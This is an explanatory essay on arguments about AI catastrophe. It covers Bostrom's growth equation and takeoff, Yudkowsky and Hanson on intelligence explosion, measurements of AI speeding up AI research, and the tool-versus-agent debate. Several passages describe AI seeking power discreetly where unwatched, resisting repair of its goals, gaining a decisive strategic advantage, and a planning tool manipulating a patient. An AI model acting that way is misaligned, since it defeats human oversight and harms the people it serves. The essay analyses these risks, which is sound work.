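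Training often rewards something slightly different from what the trainers want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal can also fit the training environment and fail elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen and may go unnoticed. He denies that they become catastrophic, because more capable systems train on a much broader range of situations, and he thinks the known examples come mostly from very simple systems. Some wrong goals are also harmless, such as caring slightly too much about green tea.

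GPT-4o's refusal is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that the model can recognize what people would find monstrous, but under the orthogonality thesis, a system can do that without having the goal of avoiding it. A system could also answer politely in conversation and still act differently when pursuing a real task. A proper test of the objection requires observing what trained systems do when they have the chance to seize an advantage that would help them.

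Training may also fail to remove the tendency. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. If trainers punish power-seeking whenever they notice it, they may end up rewarding systems that seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. The paper also reports an experiment in which language models played games, and the models fine-tuned to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

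The objection from training still removes one support for the early argument. Training does not choose among possible goals at random, so the fact that most possible goals are wrong does not make a wrong goal nearly certain. How often training produces a dangerous goal depends on the training method, and could differ greatly between two systems with the same optimization power.

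## Bostrom's growth equation: optimization power divided by recalcitrance

An AI with a dangerous goal can do little harm while it is weak. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long a machine of roughly human intelligence would take to become far more intelligent than any person. He described its growth with an equation:

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*.

*I* is the system's intelligence, *t* is time, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance. Intelligence rises faster when more effort goes into raising it and more slowly when it is harder to raise.

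### Effort, recalcitrance and crossover

Bostrom's "optimization power" is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Yudkowsky used the term for a different quantity, measured in bits, which depends on how improbable an achieved outcome is. A team that works for ten years on a design that fails has supplied plenty of optimization power in Bostrom's sense, though it has achieved nothing. A machine that always achieves its goals may have enormous optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense even if nobody, including the machine, is working to improve it.

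Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard a system is to improve. If a year's work yields half as much progress as the same work did the year before, recalcitrance has doubled. *Superintelligence 6*, the 2014 reading-group guide to this chapter, notes that the equation is true by definition, because *R* is effort (*O*) divided by the resulting rate of progress. Any prediction must come from further claims about how *O* and *R* change.

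Effort comes from the project building the system, the wider world, and the system itself. The wider world contributes, for example, when a chip company makes faster processors, even if the company doesn't know about the project. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to supply most of the effort.

The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and drove their cars, a 10% improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would be noticeable.

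Growth need not speed up suddenly at crossover. Suppose that recalcitrance is 1, outsiders always supply 9 units of effort, and the system supplies as many units as its intelligence, which starts at 1. The system reaches crossover when its intelligence passes 9, but total effort grows at the same percentage rate before and after. Crossover matters because, from then on, the system could maintain most of its growth rate even if everyone else stopped working on it.

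Bostrom called the rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff, and he classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People could set up new institutions during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Bostrom thought the takeoff would probably be fast or moderate, but he did not rule out a slow one.

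### Why Bostrom expected machines to improve easily

Bostrom compared several ways of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health soon run into steeply diminishing returns. Genetic selection might become easier as the methods improve, but each generation takes decades to grow up. Organisations are very recalcitrant, since people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a few percent more productive each year.

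Bostrom thought that machine intelligence might be much easier to raise. A project might lack only one key insight, and then advance abruptly when somebody finds it. A project that runs on modest hardware could buy far more. A machine that could read at human level could absorb the contents of the Internet very quickly. Progress might also look slower than it was. If a system uses whichever of two methods works better, nobody sees the weaker method improving until it overtakes the other. People may also not notice gains among machines they regard as stupid.

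Bostrom also expected effort to increase. A machine near the human level would attract money and researchers, and after crossover its own growing ability would add to the effort. Rising effort alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff, and falling recalcitrance would speed it up.

### Solving the equation

The equation's consequences are easiest to see in cases that can be solved exactly. In each case, intelligence starts at 1 and all constants are 1. "*O* = *I*" means that the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence.

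| Effort *O* | Recalcitrance *R* | Intelligence at time *t* | At *t* = 0.9 | At *t* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + *t* | 1.90 | 6 |
| *I* | 1 | *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | 2.46 | 148 |
| *I* | 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | no value: diverges at *t* = 1 |
| *I* | *I* | 1 + *t* | 1.90 | 6 |
| *I* | *I*² | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.67 | 3.32 |

With constant recalcitrance, a self-improving system grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth becomes hyperbolic, and intelligence in the model reaches infinity in a finite time. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so something the model leaves out must eventually stop the growth.

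If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains nothing by improving itself and follows the same path as a system that gets constant effort from outside. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, the self-improving system grows more slowly than that. All four self-improving systems in the table satisfy Good's description of machines that design better machines, but only one diverges.

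Early observations may not show which growth curve a system is following. Suppose recalcitrance falls very slowly, as *I*<sup>−0.1</sup>. At *t* = 0.9 intelligence is 2.57, only slightly above the 2.46 of exponential growth. By *t* = 5 it is 1,024, compared with 148 under exponential growth, and at *t* = 10 it diverges.

### Yudkowsky's folded graph

Bostrom's equation condenses an idea from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Optimization and the Singularity", later published as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky distinguished an optimizing process from the things it makes. Natural selection makes cats, but a cat's genes have almost no effect on how natural selection works. Rare exceptions, such as the invention of sex, began new eras in the history of life. Likewise, human inventions build on earlier ones, but the brain that produces them has changed little since the first farmers.

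In Yudkowsky's account, the history of life therefore consists of optimizers working at a nearly constant rate whose products improve at an accelerating rate. He suggested plotting "optimization power in" against "optimized product out". An AI that could redesign itself completely would, metaphorically, fold this graph in on itself, because its products would include a better optimizer. (The essay uses "optimization power" for what goes in, as Bostrom later did, but it also describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets, which is the idea behind the measure in bits.)

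The table shows how growth changes when a product starts to supply the effort that improves it. If the product has improved exponentially under constant effort, with *O* = 1 and *dI*/*dt* = *I*, its recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/*I*. Once the product supplies the effort, so that *O* = *I*, the growth rate becomes *I*², and *I* diverges at *t* = 1 if it starts at 1. This result assumes that the earlier effort was constant. If the number of inventors was also rising, recalcitrance fell more slowly than 1/*I* or did not fall at all.

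Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI might need exponentially more rewriting for each equal step of improvement. He answered that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to human ancestors, and that successive steps had not taken exponentially longer. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy and good for qualitative predictions at best.

Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) named the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at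 a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

The reactor's output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and moved the control rod a few inches at a time. Someone who knew only that the reactor had stayed under control so far, and kept adding uranium to see what happened, would have had no warning. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers understood their materials much less well than Fermi understood his.

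He then described how different values of *k* might affect AI. If returns on thinking are logarithmic, self-improvement soon stalls. Suppose 1,000 units of work yield ln(1,000), or about 6.908, units of improvement, and the AI adds these to its work. The next yield is about 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, machines gradually speed up the world economy. If it is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains at once by rewriting software or acquiring existing computers, it can advance a long way before it needs a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected this last outcome.

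### What fast growth adds to the danger

According to the argument from goals, a sufficiently powerful AI would probably cause a catastrophe. Rapid growth makes that more worrying, partly because an AI's present weakness becomes poor evidence of safety. In Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, an AI too weak to improve itself does nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. An AI slightly above the threshold for self-improvement might look much the same for a while and then far surpass people.

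Rapid growth also reduces the chance to correct mistakes. People normally make technology safer by watching it fail and fixing it. If engineers need a month to find and repair a fault in an AI's goal, an AI that doubles its abilities every year will be about 6% more capable by the time they finish. One that doubles them every three days will be about a thousand times more capable, and by the argument about self-preservation it may have a reason to resist the repair. Yudkowsky concluded that plans to restrain or punish AIs after they misbehave are unlikely to work in the long run.

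Finally, one project might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. If two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival when abilities double every year, and 67 million times as capable when they double every week. On the slowest curve in the table, the ratio of their abilities shrinks towards 1, so the rival practically catches up.

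A decisive advantage also requires that greater intelligence give power in the world, which is a separate claim. Yudkowsky himself wrote that fast growth need not be bad news. He thought high returns mainly made the outcome depend more on what people had done beforehand.

### Hanson and the wider world

Robin Hanson, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and in a later review of Bostrom's book, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's argument in 2013 but warned that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. According to the summary, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, even with billions of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries. One AI is tiny beside that economy, so most improvements to AI will come from elsewhere, and the first human-level machines will add only a little to them.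 Hanson still expected extraordinary change, with the world economy doubling every month to every year, but thought it would be widely shared.

Hanson also asked why other tools that improve tool-making had not led to explosive growth. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, had proposed using computers to build better computer tools, which would help build still better ones. Computers improved enormously, but Engelbart's project did not outpace the rest of the world.

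Yudkowsky replied that no earlier invention had let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. People used better tools with the same kind of brain as before, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. This difference is real and explains why economic history may be a poor guide, but Hanson's point about shares still holds. In Bostrom's terms, the system's own effort has to become large compared with the wider world's, and a system can be capable of redesigning itself long before then.

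### Doubts in the reading group

*Superintelligence 6* reconstructs Bostrom's case in ten steps, including some assumptions he did not state, and its author did not think the case succeeded. It describes one step as the most controversial, the claim that effort and recalcitrance before crossover will either cause explosive growth on their own or bring crossover quickly. One commenter observed that effort devoted to promising projects often rises without any of them coming to rival the world in producing what they need. The commenter wanted figures for how much effort would rise and where crossover was, but Bostrom had given neither.

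Others doubted that an AI at the human level would still have easy improvements available. If reading the Internet makes a machine much better, its builders would surely have made it do so long before it reached that level, and if extra hardware is cheap and useful, they would already have bought it. These gains would be huge only for an AI that reached the human level without having used any of them. Later developments favour this objection, because companies train language models with enormous amounts of text and hardware from the start. One reply was that a machine just below some threshold might be unable to read at all, but this requires an explanation of why the threshold exists. Another was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for hardware, but that would help a small team with little money much more than a project that already had a government's budget.

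The guide also checked whether money speeds up research, using renewable energy as its example. Public funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but several measures of technical progress hardly responded, and some followed almost straight lines. One case chosen for convenience can't settle much, but it is a reason not to assume that a large increase in investment would bring a matching increase in progress.

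### Data and rising difficulty

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complained that Bostrom never mentioned that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. This is not quite fair, since Bostrom expected diminishing returns for several ways of raising intelligence. But Bostrom's case for a quick rise to superintelligence does depend on recalcitrance not growing much after crossover. Benthall modeled both optimization power and recalcitrance as rising linearly with intelligence. The growth rate then approaches a constant, so intelligence rises linearly instead of exponentially. He plausibly suggested that recalcitrance rises because a system makes the easy discoveries first and must search longer for the rest.

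He then looked at one ability, prediction, which nearly every other skill requires. An ideal reasoner starts with a prior, meaning its initial probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates them as data come in. Benthall listed four ways to predict better:

- Calculate the update more accurately. Nothing can beat a perfectly accurate calculation.
- Calculate it faster. The hardware sets the maximum speed.
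- Start with a better prior. A system can't choose one intelligently without data, since the prior is by definition what it believed before it had any.
- Get better data. There is no fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world.

He concluded that no system could undergo an intelligence explosion by rewriting its algorithms alone, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

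Exact updating is far too slow for most real problems, so a machine may start far below the limit, with enormous room to improve its approximations. A designer can also try many starting points for a successor and keep those that predict well. Benthall's point about data is stronger, because a machine that needs the results of a two-year drug trial can't get them in a week by thinking faster. An AI might, however, get more data by gaining access to instruments and laboratories, and Benthall acknowledged that how hard this would be depends on the AI's surroundings.

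Whether growth is linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. If intelligence rises by one point a year, and each point doubles the number of problems a system can solve, then that number grows exponentially. In Yudkowsky's chess example, exponential increases in computing power raise a program's rating linearly, but each equal gain in rating multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about the same factor. Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, so calling its growth linear or exponential means little until someone specifies a measure.

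In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argued that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort. This is strong evidence that recalcitrance usually rises, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI could also make research effort rise much faster than it ever did when all researchers were human.

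### A condition that can be tested

Cunningham and colleagues expressed this relation between effort and difficulty as a condition with measurable parts. They called growth a self-sustaining acceleration if the percentage growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. This depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement changes when AI algorithms improve by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls. For the self-improving systems in the table above, the elasticity is 1 for constant recalcitrance, 2 for recalcitrance of 1/*I*, 0 for *I*, and −1 for *I*².

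To estimate the loop's strength, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, so training a model to a given level takes correspondingly less computing power. That gain adds about one point to the index. The loop sustains itself only if the extra point raises research effort by at least another 15%; otherwise, each round is smaller than the one before.

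To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compared two versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a *k* of roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high and noted that staff time is only one part of research effort, but they also thought the gain per point was increasing.

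The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Changing that figure alone gives a *k* of about 1.18, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. If staff are twice as productive rather than four times, and the other original assumptions hold, *k* is 0.28. The formula helps show which measurements matter, but they are still too rough to show which side of the threshold the loop is on.

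The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and the other step then determines the pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements help only if the models are also larger.

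Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which speed up AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A loop could quickly improve a system's performance at coding and other easily checked work while its skill at negotiation or strategy improved slowly. This matters for Bostrom's argument because a system that was superb at designing algorithms but mediocre at everything else would have a less obvious route to a decisive strategic advantage.

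Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar threshold with a model that includes delay. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements amplify themselves when this ratio exceeds 1. Better funding can make progress very fast without changing the ratio, so rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification. A self-amplifying process can also look ordinary at first. Even with unlimited effort, the time needed to build and deploy each new model limits the pace. If the ratio is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double more often than every six months. That would rule out Bostrom's fast takeoff while cycles stayed that long, though a better AI might shorten them.

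Burtsev's model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories gets back 0.6 of any improvement through its own work and 0.5 of any improvement the other makes. Neither loop is self-sustaining alone, but together they add up to 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. An explosion could therefore happen across an industry without any one project getting far ahead of the others, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky expected.

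### Measuring AI's part in AI research

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. Using the company's benchmark index, it estimated that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The range widened to 1.3 to 3 when METR included other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain too.

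Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. METR also warned that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

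Outsiders can't fully check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that public models alone could still fit a steady trend with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

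These figures allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's crossover. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or nearly two fifths of current progress. This ignores any help AI gave in the earlier period. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Both figures are below one half, but neither measures effort as Bostrom defined it. The crossover also depends on treating contributions as additive. METR found that researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and an assistant may achieve little without the person who directs it.

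OpenAI's figures show the same dependence on people. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. If people still have to do the harder steps, those steps can slow the whole process, as in the example of two training costs.

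Staff surveys give much larger but less trustworthy numbers. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's known difficulty in judging their own speed-up. If employees were working 12 times as fast and the company was advancing only twice as fast, something other than their working speed would have to be holding research back.

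Faster progress can also come from ordinary discoveries. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method of this kind can raise the pace once without making the next discovery easier.

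METR's finding is harder to explain that way, because METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The finding is good evidence that the feedback Bostrom described now exists and is large enough to matter. But if a company doubles its pace while also adding staff and computing power, that doesn't show the acceleration would continue without those additions. A direct test would hold staff and computing power fixed and measure whether each new model still shortened the time to the next.

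Anthropic redacted the causes of its speed-up in AI development because publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, much of the company's advantage consists of methods that competitors could copy. Secrecy would then help Anthropic keep its lead, making a decisive strategic advantage more likely, while leaks would narrow the lead and speed up everyone else.

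## Capable systems without open-ended goals

However quickly an AI improves, the argument from goals applies only if the AI has a goal in the outside world that more time, resources or control would keep helping it achieve. A system can solve very hard problems without such an open-ended goal, and this is the main objection to measuring danger by capability alone.

One commenter on the LessWrong forum thought that the phrase "optimization process" hid the difficulty, because people who use it in place of "intelligence" soon picture a machine that changes its surroundings to reach a fixed result. That description fits a frightening AI but almost nothing that people ordinarily call intelligent. The commenter gave the example of a program that designs aircraft wings by running a vast number of trials in an airflow simulator. It optimizes the simulated wing and does nothing to real ones. An AI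 that set out to improve real wings would need a model of the world and a goal that refers to objects in it, which is much harder to build. The commenter considered AIs with goals of this kind a tiny and so far purely theoretical class of intelligences.

Another participant answered, much as Yudkowsky had, that "optimizer" was simply the broader word. Even if it is, an argument about machines that steer the world doesn't automatically hold for everything the word covers.

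### Four test cases

A chess engine such as Deep Blue searches through legal moves and ranks only the board positions they lead to. Deep Blue could not represent being turned off, so it could not reason its way to resisting shutdown, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would. A thousand times the hardware would make the engine play better but would not lead it to resist. Omohundro's argument applies only to a robot that also models its computer, its owner and the room they are in, and that ranks outcomes in that larger world.

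Natural selection makes genes more common if their carriers leave more offspring. It changes the world, but it compares only variants that already exist. A gene that reduces reproduction now becomes rarer, even if it would have led to a gain later. Natural selection therefore can't seek resources or self-preservation as means to an end, so that part of the early argument doesn't apply to it. It can still defeat people's efforts as thoroughly as a deliberate plan would, as when bacteria resistant to an antibiotic survive treatment and multiply.

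DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Training brought its predictions closer to shapes that laboratories had measured. When a biologist uses the trained network, it refines an estimate of one protein's shape and stops. A correct prediction picks out a minute fraction of the possible shapes, so it would score very highly in bits. But AlphaFold doesn't choose among states of the world, and money or self-preservation would still be of no use to a better version. The early argument therefore doesn't apply to it, though a person could misuse its predictions.

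A language model answering a single question is harder to classify. Its developers train it first to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. It produces its answer piece by piece and then stops. Neither survival nor extra computers would help it name the capital of Peru. However, the model has learned from text by people who had goals. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents although it had only learned to predict text. A model that can describe how an ambitious politician would win an election has to represent the goal, the obstacles and the steps. The early argument has little force for a single answer, but it becomes relevant once a program feeds the model's answers back to it and lets it act on them.

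### The exchange over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the objection in 2012, before general question-answering machines existed. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and criticised it on several grounds in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprinted the part about what he called tool AI.

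Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings and get another. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and probably in a general AI too. He therefore thought it was a mistake to say that a tool "wants" anything or to expect it to deceive its users.

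Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI confined and allowed only to answer questions. Writers at the institute usually pictured an oracle as an agent with a goal of its own, whereas a tool would have no goal that gave it a reason to escape. He also noted that Omohundro had defined AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so Omohundro had assumed what Karnofsky disputed.

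Karnofsky anticipated three replies. The first was that a general AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. The second was that a tool needs to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend collecting more, leaving people to decide. The third was that some developers might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He accepted this possibility but thought it called for security measures, since people reckless enough to do it would be unlikely to delay their project for the institute's theories.

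Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) focused on the tool's internal workings. In Karnofsky's sketch, the program goes through all possible actions, predicts the result of each and reports the best. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a plan with thirty steps and ten options at each step has 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions, too many to check. A real planner therefore finds a good plan, not necessarily the best, and which one it finds depends on its search methods as well as on the user's request.

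The person reading the plan may be unable to check it. The full justification for one of Deep Blue's moves was a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence because it predicts that the resulting protein would cure cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. If the tool were required to make its plans understandable, it would have to model its reader and choose explanations by their predicted effect on the reader's beliefs, so the reader's mind would become part of what it optimizes.

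Yudkowsky used a forum member's example to illustrate the danger. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is near and unavoidable, so it gives that answer. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. If the designer instead scores the tool on how well things turn out, it may tell the patient something false because doing so leads to a better result. Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to only make suggestions is "in the end, just more English" until somebody turns it into safe mathematics.

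The example depends on how the designer specifies the prediction. A commenter on the reprinted objection noted that a tool might predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or if the tool displays it. A tool that makes only the first kind of prediction ignores the effect of its own words, so it wouldn't choose them for that effect. The patient's case requires the second kind. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that a small design choice can turn a tool into a manipulator, but not that every powerful tool will become one. In a comment under Karnofsky's original post, Yudkowsky rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. He didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but he claimed that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier.

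He also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without waiting for anyone's approval. People notice the programs that advise them because those programs have to communicate with them.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern turned this last point into a general prediction. People use advice because they want results. They use Google Maps to reach a destination, and a self-driving car gets them there with less effort. Someone who wants to profit from brief movements in share prices would rather have a program that trades than one that recommends trades.

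The pressure to remove human approval increases as the AI gets faster. Suppose a program takes one second to decide and a person takes another second to approve the decision. Removing the person halves the total time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the total is 1.01 seconds, and removing the person makes the process 101 times as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where each player could consult a computer, human judgement at first helped greatly. Gwern reports that by around 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

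A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described the same progression on a small scale. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to keep such programs from doing damage only through long experience and many errors, and they still surprised him.

Gwern also thought that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. The best agent should also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can if it refrains from acting. Gwern acknowledged that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

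The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. The AI is one of your most valuable resources, so if you ask it for the best plan your resources allow, that plan may put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

Companies have behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cites OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoting agents in 2025. But an agent need not have an open-ended goal. A customer will pay for an agent that books a flight and then stops, and would not want it to pursue anything further. Likewise, a system that chooses its next experiment can learn faster without having any aim beyond the current problem. Gwern's economic argument is strong evidence that people will let AI systems act, but much weaker evidence about how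 far those systems will go to complete a task.

### Optimized systems and optimizing systems

Training optimizes a network but doesn't necessarily make the network an optimizer, so it is uncertain whether training gives it goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) draws this distinction and defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

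"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. The usual example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people pursue food, affection and many other things, and often use contraception.

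Confusing the two levels leads to mistakes even with simple systems. *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates this with Deep Blue. Its engineers wanted to beat Kasparov, win fame and get promoted, but Deep Blue only searched for good chess moves. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures because an engineer predicted what its switch would do. The thermostat itself makes no predictions, so if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will keep the heater running indefinitely.

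Training, however intense, adjusts a network according to its outputs. Two networks that give the same answers to every training example get the same score for accuracy, even if one searches for plans and the other follows a long list of rules. So one can't infer that a network has a goal from the amount of computing power spent on training it, or from how improbable such an accurate network would be by chance. Both measure how hard the training procedure optimized. AlphaFold was also trained intensively, and predicting protein structures didn't require it to plan anything in the outside world.

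Some tasks favour planning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who memorizes turns with one who learns the street map. A town with 100 destinations has 9,900 ordered pairs of starting point and destination, so the driver who memorizes turns may need thousands of separate routes. The driver who learns the map needs only that map and a method for finding routes on it, and can also get around a closed road. Memorizing the turns is simpler for someone who only drives to work. Training on a wide range of long tasks is therefore more likely to produce a planner than training on one fixed kind of question, but it would take experiments to find out how much more likely.

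One useful way to test whether a system has a goal is to interfere with it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that drags a cricket to its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp changed its routine after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in. Both wasps would have looked equally purposeful before Fabre interfered. It is much better evidence of a goal if a system finds a new route to the same result when the usual one fails than if it succeeds under normal conditions, though even a flexible wasp might just have a slightly better set of rules.

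### Whether enough capability brings goals with it

Yudkowsky and Soares think that behaviour of this kind is part of being good at steering the world. They call it "wantlike" to avoid claiming that a machine has feelings. On their account, evolution kept producing animals that acted as if they wanted things because flexible strategies work against a greater range of obstacles. Slight improvements in imagination and planning were useful long before human brains existed, so an AI needn't cross any sharp line either. They argue that developers who reward success at harder and harder tasks will get more driven systems, whether or not they ask for it.

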